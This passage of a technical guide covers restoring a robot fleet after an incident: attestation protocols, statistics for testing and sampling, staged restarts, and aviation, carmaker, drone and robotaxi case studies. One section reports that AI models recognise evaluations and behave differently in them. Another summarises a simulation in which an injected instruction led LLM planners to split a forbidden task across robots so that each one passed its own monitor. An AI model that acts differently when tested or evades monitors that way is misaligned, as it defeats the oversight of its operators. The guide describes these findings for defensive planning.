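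2. The root of trust reads the installed software and combines it with the challenge and a secret key.
3. The robot sends the result to the verifier.
4. The verifier compares it with the value it expects from the approved image.

The calculation in the second step is often

reply = MAC(key, software, challenge)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can calculate without the key and that changes if any input changes. Without a fresh challenge, an infected robot could send a correct reply it recorded before the infection. The key also has to be inaccessible to ordinary software, because otherwise malicious code could keep a copy of the clean image and use it to calculate the right answer.

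A robot loads its software in stages, so the root of trust also needs a record of each stage. Many computers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, give the rule for updating one of the chip's registers:

new value = hash(old value, latest measurement)

The firmware measures the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader measures the operating system, and so on. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious boot loader can't remove its own measurement after it has started.

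### Attesting many robots together

In collective attestation, devices combine their replies so that the verifier doesn't have to query each one separately. Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to SEDA, a 2015 protocol that arranges devices in a tree. Each device adds its own reply to those from the devices below it and passes the result up, and the device at the top sends the verifier one combined reply. Later protocols made combining replies more efficient or let the verifier choose which devices to check.

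ESAU, which Hsu and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses a tree and puts a TPM in every device. Each device combines its authentication code with those from below:

combined code = code 1 ⊕ code 2 ⊕ code 3 …

The symbol ⊕ means that each result bit is 1 if the two input bits differ and 0 if they match. The combined code is therefore no longer than a single one, and the server can calculate what it should be. The devices also pass along their software measurements, so the server can identify any device that reports unapproved software. If the combined code is wrong, the server can't easily tell which device caused the error. It could find one bad reply among 1,000 in about ten rounds by testing half of the group, then half of that half, and so on.

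ESAU also lets the owner catch a server that reports false results. The TPM holds a secret that it releases only if the device's software measurement is correct. The device needs this secret to calculate a new encryption key, so an owner who can connect using that key has separate evidence that the software is unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues found that one attestation took about 529 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. In their simulation of 100,000 devices, attestation took 3.20 seconds with two branches at each device, 2.07 with four and 1.67 with eight. These times may be optimistic, because a two-branch tree of that size has about 17 layers, and in another test a single path took 0.87 seconds with one layer and 5.3 seconds with five. ESAU was slower than SEDA and two other protocols in the comparison because TPM operations take time.

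ESAU assumes that the attacker works only through software, that the network doesn't change, and that the owner set up each TPM in a secure environment. Robots can usually keep the network fixed only while they are parked. ESAU also assumes that the cloud server may try to read the owner's data but that no attacker has compromised it, so after an intrusion into the central service, the operator would have to run the protocol from a newly built server.

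The example fleet would gain little from collective attestation. Checking 1,000 robots one at a time, at 529 milliseconds each, takes about nine minutes, which hardly matters in a ten-day job. The tree also requires robots to relay one another's messages, which quarantine is supposed to prevent. The operator should connect each robot directly to the attestation server, preferably by cable. Combining replies makes more sense for 100,000 devices, because checking them one at a time would take nearly 15 hours.

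### What a correct reply leaves open

A correct reply is evidence of which code was loaded at one moment, if the root of trust is sound. If an attacker has extracted the secret key from the hardware, the replies are worthless. Robots left unguarded in public places therefore also need a physical inspection for tampering.

The reply also covers only the parts that the root of trust measured. If it measured the main computer but not the 12 motor controllers, malicious firmware in a knee's controller would not change the reply.

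An intruder can also compromise a robot after it passes the check. If it passes at 9:00 and waits on an open network until 17:00, the intruder has eight hours to reach it. The attestation server should check it again immediately before release. For devices in use, Hsu and colleagues suggest a full attestation every 30 to 60 minutes, with each device checking its own measurements every two to five seconds in between.

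Some attacks leave the installed code unchanged but make the processor run it in the wrong order. Proof of execution partly addresses this. The root of trust produces a valid reply only if a chosen function ran correctly after the challenge arrived, and the reply also covers the function's output. A gripper could use it to prove that a force reading came from the approved sensor program, though the reading could still be wrong if the sensor is bent.

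Earlier versions of proof of execution had to suspend all other programs while the function ran, which a balancing robot can't safely do. Joia Neto and colleagues built a version that allows interruptions but detects interference with the function. They ran it with an unmodified operating system on a small commercial processor and found the overhead modest.

### Testing the AI model

Attestation can confirm that a robot has the approved AI model by checking the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This check does not show whether the model behaves well.

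If the robots' models match, the operator can pool the short tests that every robot takes, because they all test the same model. One robot that stops for a dummy in 20 trials out of 20 could still fail to stop up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. If all 800 warehouse robots do the same, that makes 16,000 trials without a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate from a fault in the shared model falls to about 1 in 5,300. The pooled result applies only to the conditions in the trials, so it is poor evidence of whether the robots would stop for a child or for an adult carrying a mirror.

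Each robot still needs its own behavioural test because its camera, stored memory and settings affect what the model does. The tests should consist of whole tasks with changes along the way. A tester might ask for a box, move it as the robot approaches, and then step into the robot's path. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

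Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this ability increases with each generation. Researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

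The models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it measured whether they respected warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it measured whether they resisted malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly comparable, and the models were writing software, not moving robots. Still, a robot might treat a wet-floor sign in an empty test bay as a trick and drive past it, but obey the same sign in a hospital.

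A test can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is. Watching the model in use doesn't fully solve the problem either. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on those tests and reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

The operator can make robot tests more realistic by replaying tasks from the fleet's own logs, using an ordinary aisle after hours and varying the objects and people. It should then compare error rates in the test with those from normal work before the fault. A large difference suggests the test is a poor guide. Even if the test is realistic, the operator still needs evidence from the first robots back at work.

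### Robots that pass alone and fail together

Some faults appear only when robots work as a group. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated a team of four robots with AI planners. A misleading instruction in the planners' input data led them to divide a forbidden task among the four robots. Each robot took only permitted actions and passed its own monitor's checks. A monitor that combined the records from all four detected the violation and identified the robots involved.

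When reports went missing in the simulation, an ordinary central monitor sometimes gave a false all-clear, while the new design marked the result as unknown. The researchers assumed that the robots reported their own actions honestly, which an operator can't assume after an intrusion.

Something similar could happen by accident in a warehouse. Suppose a goods lift can carry 1,000 kg and each loaded robot weighs 300 kg. Every robot passes its own weight check, but if four enter the lift together, they overload it by 200 kg.

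The operator can't test every combination, since even 80 robots at one site make 3,160 pairs. But it can list the limits that apply to the group, such as lift loads, charger capacity and how many robots may wait near a fire exit. Testers can then run about ten robots together in a closed area and try to make them exceed each limit.

### How many bad robots get through

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 robots are bad, and the checklist catches 95% of bad robots but wrongly fails 1% of healthy ones. On average, the results would be:

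| | Bad robots | Healthy robots |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in quarantine | 19 | 10 |
| Released | 1 | 970 |

Checking each unit reduces the share of bad robots in the working fleet from 2% to about 0.1%. However, the chance of catching all 20 bad robots is only 36%, and about a third of the robots in quarantine are healthy.

False alarms add up when there are several checks. If each of the five checks had an independent 1% chance of failing a healthy robot, about 48 healthy robots would fail at least one. Repeating two hours of work on each would take 96 technician-hours, or about half a day for the 25 technicians.

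A technician should find out why a robot failed a test before anyone releases it. Staff will be tempted to repeat the test instead and release any robot that passes the second time. If they did this with all 29 robots in quarantine, they would release nearly all of the ten healthy ones, but also about one of the 19 bad ones. One bad robot does $10,000 of expected harm a day, while keeping ten healthy robots for another day costs $4,000.

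A second check of the robots that passed can find the bad robot the first check missed, but only if it looks for something different. Malicious code that stays inactive during a picking test will probably stay inactive when the tester repeats it. Suppose a different check takes half an hour per robot, costs $60 an hour in labour, and also catches 95% of bad robots. Checking all 971 robots would cost about $37,000, including lost service. The second check is worth that cost if the bad robot would otherwise work for more than about four days before anyone noticed.

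### When a sample is enough

Checking only some of the robots saves time, but a clean sample rules out less than it seems to. If technicians choose 60 of the 1,000 robots at random and find nothing wrong, up to about 47 robots in the fleet, or nearly 5%, could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

Rare faults need much larger samples. The numbers below assume that the check never misses a bad robot.

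| Bad robots among 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57 |
| 20 | 138 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 2 | 776 |
| 1 | 950 |

In the last row, a sample of 950 leaves out 50 robots, so a single bad robot has a 5% chance of going unchecked.

Whether to check every robot depends on the cost of missing a bad one. In the example fleet, each check costs about $153, which covers two hours of work at $60 an hour and two hours of lost service. A bad robot that works for three days before anyone notices does $30,000 of expected harm. Checking a robot is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of being bad. Finding no bad robots in a sample of 60 can't rule out a rate nearly ten times as high. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 450 clean checks, which is almost half the fleet.

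Checking a sample of robots is enough for something the robots share, such as a software image or a new inspection procedure. It is also enough for a unit fault that does little harm, such as a scratched casing, but not for a dangerous one. Supervisors can use a sample to check the technicians' work as well. If they recheck 60 finished robots and find no mistakes, the technicians have probably made mistakes on fewer than one robot in 20.

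### The Boeing 737 MAX 9 inspections

In January 2024, US airlines had to return grounded aircraft to service one at a time. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but several passengers were injured. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft with the same panel and estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

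Agreeing on the procedure took much longer. Boeing issued instructions on 8 January and was revising them the next day. On 12 January the FAA asked for data from 40 trial inspections, which airlines finished by 17 January. A review board then examined the procedure, and the FAA (2024) approved it on 24 January, 18 days after the grounding.

The procedure required technicians to inspect certain bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both door plugs and dozens of related components, tighten the fasteners to the correct torque, and repair anything damaged or abnormal. Alaska Airlines (2024) expected this to take up to 12 hours per aircraft. Its technicians started that night, and the first of its MAX 9s carried passengers again on 26 January.

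During preliminary inspections, Alaska Airlines technicians saw loose hardware on some aircraft, and United Airlines found bolts that needed tightening, according to Flightradar24's *The 737-9 MAX grounding*. United planned to remove two rows of seats and a section of wall lining to reach each panel, then have five technicians work on each aircraft for several hours.

The FAA used the sample of 40 to judge the procedure, then required the full procedure on all 171 aircraft. This made sense because loose bolts are a unit fault. For the older 737-900ER, which has the same door plug design, the FAA (2024) only recommended a visual inspection. The FAA considered the original design safe, and the difference is consistent with a problem in how Boeing had assembled the newer aircraft.

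Eighteen of Alaska's 65 aircraft had received thorough inspections during recent heavy maintenance, so the airline kept flying them on 6 January. It withdrew them later that day when the FAA's order arrived, because it didn't know whether the earlier work would meet the new requirements. A robot operator may face the same question about units serviced a week before a stop. An old inspection should count only if its record covers every item on the new checklist.

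Missing records also contributed to the accident. *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, reports that nobody had properly documented the work on the door plug, so no quality inspection of its closure took place. If an inspection happens only when a worker files a form, it will be missed whenever the worker forgets the form. The operator of a robot fleet should open a record for every unit when it enters quarantine, and the release system should block any unit whose record has a blank entry.

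The grounding forced Alaska to cancel 110 to 150 flights a day, and Boeing paid Alaska's parent company $162 million in initial compensation (Alaska Air Group, 2024). United Airlines (2024) put its own loss at about $200 million and said it would otherwise have made a quarterly profit. United had 79 of the aircraft, and both amounts come to about $2.5 million per aircraft.

Most of the delay came before the final inspections could start. If the example fleet stood idle for 18 days while people agreed on a checklist, it would lose $7.2 million of service, more than three times the cost of the ten-day reinstallation. An operator can write most of the checklist in advance, because the identity, software and calibration checks don't depend on the fault. Trying the checklist on ten robots would take about 20 technician-hours and show whether two hours per robot is realistic. The test for the fault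 itself has to wait until engineers know what went wrong, and hidden malicious code may take longer to understand than a loose bolt.

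## Returning the fleet to service in stages

After a full shutdown, the operator has to restart the central service first, because even robots that have passed every check depend on it. The operator should then bring the robots back in groups small enough that a fault the testers missed can't do much harm.

### The restart order

Each system should start after the ones it relies on:

1. Power and the network.
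2. Identity and key services, which confirm who is logging in and hold the secret keys that systems use to recognise one another.
3. The update server, with the approved software images.
4. Monitoring, which collects logs and raises alarms.
5. The robots.

The robots should start after the update server and monitoring, although managers will want to start them earlier because they earn the money. A robot that starts before the update server may run an old image, and one that starts before monitoring leaves no central record of its first mistakes. After an intrusion, engineers should also test each rebuilt system before starting the next, because an infected identity server could let an intruder into everything that starts after it.

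### Circular dependence

Two systems have a circular dependence if each needs the other before it can start. Nobody notices in normal use, because both are always running. The problem appears only after everything has been off at once. The example fleet's central service might have these needs:

| System | What it needs before it can start |
|---|---|
| Network | Power |
| Identity server | The network, and a key from the key store to unlock its disk |
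| Key store | The network, and an administrator who has logged in through the identity server |
| Update server | The network, the identity server and the key store |
| Monitoring | The network and the identity server |

An engineer can find dependency loops by crossing off every system whose needs are already met, then repeating until no more can be crossed off. Here, only the network can be crossed off, because the identity server and the key store each need the other to start. The update server and monitoring depend on them, so they can't start either. Giving the key store one administrator password that works without the identity server breaks the loop.

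Some circular dependencies involve things that people rarely consider part of the system. The recovery instructions may be on a shared drive that is down, and the server room door may open only when the identity server recognises a badge. The operator should keep offline copies of the instructions, phone numbers, software images and recovery keys. After the CrowdStrike update, for example, a disk recovery key stored only on another crashed computer would have been inaccessible.

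Staff also need manual access, such as a metal key for the server room and a sealed envelope of passwords that work without the network. Anyone who finds the key or the passwords can use them, so two people should open the envelope together and change the passwords afterwards.

### When every robot reconnects at once

Suppose the identity server can handle five logins a second. If all 1,000 robots in the example fleet connect at once, it needs 200 seconds to answer them. But if each robot times out after 30 seconds and retries, the server will have answered only 150 by then, and the other 850 will send a second request while their first is still in the queue. The server can then spend most of its time on requests that have already timed out, and the queue keeps growing even though nothing is broken.

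To keep the robots from all logging in at once, each one waits a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting. On average, fewer than two log in each second. A robot that fails to log in doubles its wait before each new attempt.

Charging can cause a similar overload, because many batteries will be low after a ten-day stop. If each charger draws 1.5 kilowatts, 80 robots charging together at one site draw 120 kilowatts. A circuit built for a third of that load would trip, and if the network equipment shares that circuit, staff would have to begin the restart again from its first step. Site staff should charge the robots in batches.

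### Five stages

A few robots, called the first group, return to service before the rest, usually after a trial at a closed site. The operator then adds robots and harder conditions step by step. The plan below is for the example fleet's 800 warehouse robots, which work 20 hours a day. All the limits in the plan are invented.

| Stage | Entry condition | Observation period | Result that halts expansion | Who signs |
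|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed site: 10 robots, no people nearby | All ten have passed the release checklist, and the stop command works | 1 day (200 robot-hours) | Any collision, unexplained movement or missing log | Site manager |
| First group: 20 robots, each with a person watching | No unexplained result at the closed site, and watchers have practised stopping a robot | 2 days (800) | Any injury or near miss, or the original fault | Duty safety manager |
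| Easy conditions: 100 robots, light loads, no lifts or ramps | Error rate no worse than before the fault | 3 days (6,000) | One serious event, or twice the normal rate of minor errors | Safety manager |
| Wider area: 400 robots at five sites, normal work | Technicians have vetted every robot at those sites | 4 days (32,000) | One serious event, or the same new error at two sites | Safety manager and head of engineering |
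| Full service: all 800 | No serious event in the wider area | 30 days of extra monitoring | Any return of the original fault | The same two, plus any regulator that ordered the stop |

A halt at any stage before the last means that no more robots are added to the group. In the last stage there are none left to add, so a halt means going back to 400 robots. Operators can use the break-even rule to decide separately whether the robots already at work should stop as well.

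Hospital delivery robots need their own stages, because a clean record in a fenced warehouse is weak evidence that a robot will be safe in a corridor full of patients. The 20 attending robots return through the exchanges described earlier, with a carer in the room. Which conditions count as easy also depends on the machine. Apollo Go, for example, began reopening in Wuhan with three outlying districts.

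### The rule of three

The observation periods in the table come from a simple piece of statistics. If serious events happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, showing that serious events happen less than once in 10,000 robot-hours takes 30,000 robot-hours without one. How many days that takes depends on how many robots are working.

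| Robots at work, 20 hours a day | Days to reach 30,000 hours | Cost of keeping the rest of the 1,000 idle | Accidents on the first day if a fault causes one every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | $29.4 million | 4 |
| 100 | 15 | $5.4 million | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | None | 200 |

Releasing everything at once gives the fastest answer but exposes the most people if the answer is bad. A small group limits the harm, and it finds common faults quickly. It hardly ever finds rare ones:

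| The fault causes an accident every | Chance that 20 robots reveal it in a day | In a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 33% | 94% |
| 10,000 hours | 4% | 24% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.4% | 3% |

After a day or two, the common faults, which would have hurt the most people in a larger group, have probably shown up. Adding robots is then a cheaper way to find the remaining faults than waiting. Keeping the group at 20 for six more days would raise the chance of finding a fault that occurs once every 1,000 hours from 33% to 94%, but would cost $2.4 million in idle robots. Running 100 robots for one day would give an 86% chance of finding it and cost $360,000.

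If technicians finish 80 warehouse robots a day, the five-stage plan still loses about $1 million more in service than releasing each robot as soon as it passes. If there is a 10% chance that the new image hides a serious fault, the plan justifies that loss only if a faulty image would do about $10 million more harm under immediate release before somebody stopped it. If the fault made each robot cause a $100,000 accident every 100 hours of work, 800 robots would do $10 million of harm in about 12.5 hours. If the likely accidents are dented boxes, the operator should use a shorter plan.

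The rule of three also relies on assumptions that a fleet can easily break. It counts robot-hours the same whether they come from 1,000 robots or 20, but a day and a half of running can't reveal dormant malicious code or a seal that starts leaking after a month. Conditions also change. Waymo's autumn incidents in closed freeway lanes began about three months after its June update.

The upper limit is valid only if staff notice every event. If they miss half, the limit is 6/n and the operator needs 60,000 hours. If one event occurs in the 30,000 hours, the rate may still be low enough, but showing that would take about 47,000 hours in total. If engineers change the software in response, the count of hours should restart from zero.

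### Mixing vetted and unvetted robots

A checked robot that works among unchecked ones can be reinfected, or pick up a map that another robot has corrupted. Even without an infection, mixing the two groups makes faults harder to trace. If two robots collide at a junction and only one has the new software, engineers may struggle to tell which version caused the collision.

Technicians can avoid most mixing by clearing one whole warehouse site at a time. If they clear one site a day, plus 20 of the hospital and attending robots, the job takes ten days and no working warehouse robot shares a site with an unvetted one. Clearing eight robots a day at each of the ten warehouse sites would take just as long, but all ten sites would stay mixed until the last day.

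Even after a whole site is cleared, an infected robot that passed its checks can reinfect the others. At the rate of spread used earlier, one such robot would lead to about 58 infected robots in ten days. Engineers should therefore close the route of infection before the first group returns to service. Until they are sure they have closed it, the sites should not exchange robots, chargers or technicians' laptops, so that one missed robot can infect at most the other 79 at its site.

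### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, announced a cyberattack on 2 September 2025. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), JLR said it had proactively shut down its systems to limit the damage. Three weeks later it extended the pause in production to 1 October while it worked out a timetable for the restart.

JLR began restoring its business systems before it restarted car production. On 25 September it reported that it had increased its capacity for processing invoices, that its global parts centre was returning to full operation, and that its financial system for wholesale vehicle sales was working again. These systems let it pay suppliers, keep customers' cars on the road and bring in cash while the assembly lines were stopped.

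JLR restarted manufacturing on 8 October, roughly in the order parts flow through the company. It began with its engine and battery plants, its stamping works, and the body shop, paint shop and parts logistics centre at Solihull (JLR, 2025). The assembly lines in Nitra, Slovakia, and the Range Rover lines at Solihull were due to follow that week, and Halewood later. Production was back to normal by mid-November, according to JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), about ten weeks after the shutdown.

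JLR (2025) put its cyber-related costs at £196 million for the quarter ending 30 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies cyber incidents in the UK, estimated the cost to the whole country at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. That estimate comes from a model with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025).

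Earlier examples of the break-even rule assumed that the operator bears most of the loss when its service stops. In the JLR figures, suppliers and other businesses seem to have borne a large share, so a robot operator whose customers can't work without its machines should use a higher v than its own lost income.

Robot fleet operators can learn the most from the order in which JLR restarted its operations, because it followed what each part of the business needed from the others. JLR's statements give dates for these steps but not the tests each system had to pass. A robot operator has an advantage over a carmaker because one warehouse can usually reopen without the others, while an assembly line can't run without engines.

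### Amazon's delivery drones, 2025

Amazon began commercial deliveries with its MK30 drone in November 2024, in the Phoenix area and in College Station, Texas. It paused them on 17 January 2025 to change the software, and planned to resume once the FAA had approved the changes, according to Chain Store Age. Amazon said dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong reading of its height. It said this had never caused a safety problem.

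Bloomberg linked the pause to the December crashes of two MK30s at Amazon's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The NTSB blamed one crash on a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which made the drone lose engine power in flight, according to RecallCheck's copy of the NTSB record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Investigators found no rain in the area that day, although press reports had blamed light rain for the crash.

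Amazon said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Nobody outside the company can check that. But the crashes and the dust problem both involved altitude readings, and the test plan the FAA approved on 12 March covered updates to altitude sensing, so the two were probably at least related.

Deliveries resumed at the end of March. By then, Amazon had made 5,166 test flights with the MK30, totaling 1,300 hours, although FLYING reported 908. Even if all 1,300 hours had been free of crashes, the rule of three would only have shown that crashes happen less than about once in 430 hours. That is enough for two small sites but not for a large service. Amazon's busiest sites now make thousands of deliveries a day, according to AVweb's *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (2026). If each flight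 takes 15 minutes, 2,000 deliveries take 500 flight hours, and a site with that crash rate would lose about one drone a day.

Amazon's tests of its MK30 delivery drone had included flying it at a crane, but on 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The crane operator felt the first impact at 9:49. The second drone left the delivery centre seven minutes later, at 9:56, and struck at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), which reproduces the investigators' factual report.

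A rule that halted launches whenever a drone disappeared would probably have kept the second drone on the ground. When a fleet returns to service, this halt should be automatic, because a person can't investigate a disappearance in seven minutes, but a computer can hold the next launch in that time.

The crane also shows that an entry condition can stop being true after it is checked. Amazon's ground crew looked for obstacles at 6:58 and found none, but workers put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next check wasn't due until around midday. A robot operator that approves a site in the morning should have somebody report new scaffolding, parked lorries or closed aisles during the day.

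It is unclear whether altitude errors played any part. The drones were supposed to fly at about 200 feet, but the crane operator estimated that they hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet. Amazon briefly paused its Arizona service, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Greenawalt (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* that in August 2026 Amazon was planning to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, about six times as many as it then served.

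### Cruise, 2023 to 2024

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, planned a more gradual return than Amazon's and never completed it. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to California DMV's *ORDER OF SUSPENSION* (2023). The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is normally a good minimal risk condition.

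Cruise showed the DMV a video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another agency and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then paused its fleet nationwide.

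In April 2024 Cruise (2024) announced a plan to return its cars to service in stages. People would first drive the cars in Phoenix to map the roads, with the self-driving system off. The cars would then drive themselves with a safety driver ready to take over, and only later without one. Supervised driving began in May. Cruise (2024) planned to expand from Phoenix to six neighbouring towns as the cars met "predetermined safety benchmarks", but its announcement gave no figures for the benchmarks. By 11 June Cruise also had supervised cars in Dallas.

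The cars never reached the driverless step. On 10 December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand (GM, 2024). GM did not blame the staged return, and it might have closed the business anyway. Still, an operator needs enough money to finish all its stages. When GM stopped the funding, more than 13 months had passed since the suspension, and it expected the restructuring to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year.

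### Pressure to release early

Managers of the example fleet can see the $400,000 of income lost each day it stands still, but not the accidents that a longer test prevents. Skipping the four-day stage with 400 robots would save $640,000 and usually cause no harm, which makes the stage easier to skip again.

The people who sign off on each stage should therefore not be paid bonuses based on the robots' working hours. Anyone who wants to shorten a stage should have to write down what that would save and which faults could then go unnoticed. Without the stage in the example, the operator would have 6,000 clean hours in easy conditions and none in normal work.

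Financial help can also make suppliers and customers more willing to wait. During its restart, JLR introduced a scheme to pay qualifying suppliers up to 120 days earlier than usual, which gave them less reason to press for a quick return to full production. A robot operator could similarly pay for temporary porters at its customers' hospitals. Fatigue is another problem, because a technician on the ninth day of checking robots is more likely to tick a box without looking.

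### Closing the incident

Full service is not the end of the job. The safety manager and head of engineering should close the incident only when they can answer yes to these questions:

- Does the operator know where every robot is, and whether it has passed, is waiting for repair or has gone for scrap?
- Have engineers found the cause and closed the route that an intruder used?
- Have staff removed the emergency passwords, temporary accounts and special network connections?
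- Is there a new backup of every robot's unit state from after the repair?
- Has the fleet run without a recurrence for longer than the original fault stayed hidden?

If 997 robots in a fleet of 1,000 have passed their checks and nobody can find the other three, someone may switch one on in a storeroom six months later. The central service should therefore refuse to connect any robot without a release record. If investigators never find the cause of the incident, the operator can still run the fleet but should leave the incident open and keep the extra monitoring.

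### Recovery drills

An operator can find most of the problems described in this section before an emergency by restoring a few robots on a schedule. Every three months, technicians could pick five at random, erase them, reinstall them from the offline copies, put them through the full checklist, and time the whole process. At about $153 per robot, this would cost roughly $3,100 a year.

The drill's most valuable result is the time it takes to restore each robot. The earlier estimates are all based on two hours of work per robot. If the drill shows that it takes three, restoring the fleet will take 15 days instead of 10, and a full stop will cost $3.2 million instead of $2.2 million. The operator can then hire more technicians or simplify the work while the fleet is still earning money.

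Four drills a year add up to 20 restorations. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, as with the updates to the 20 attending robots, so the operator should plan for some spare technician time. Small drills also can't reveal the overload when 1,000 robots reconnect, so engineers have to simulate it by sending that many login requests to a test server.

Once a year, the operator should also start a copy of the central service from scratch, on spare computers with no connection to the live network. Staff should use only the printed instructions and the sealed passwords. At least one of them should be new to the job, because experienced engineers fill gaps in the instructions from memory without noticing, and they may be on holiday when the fleet really has to be stopped.
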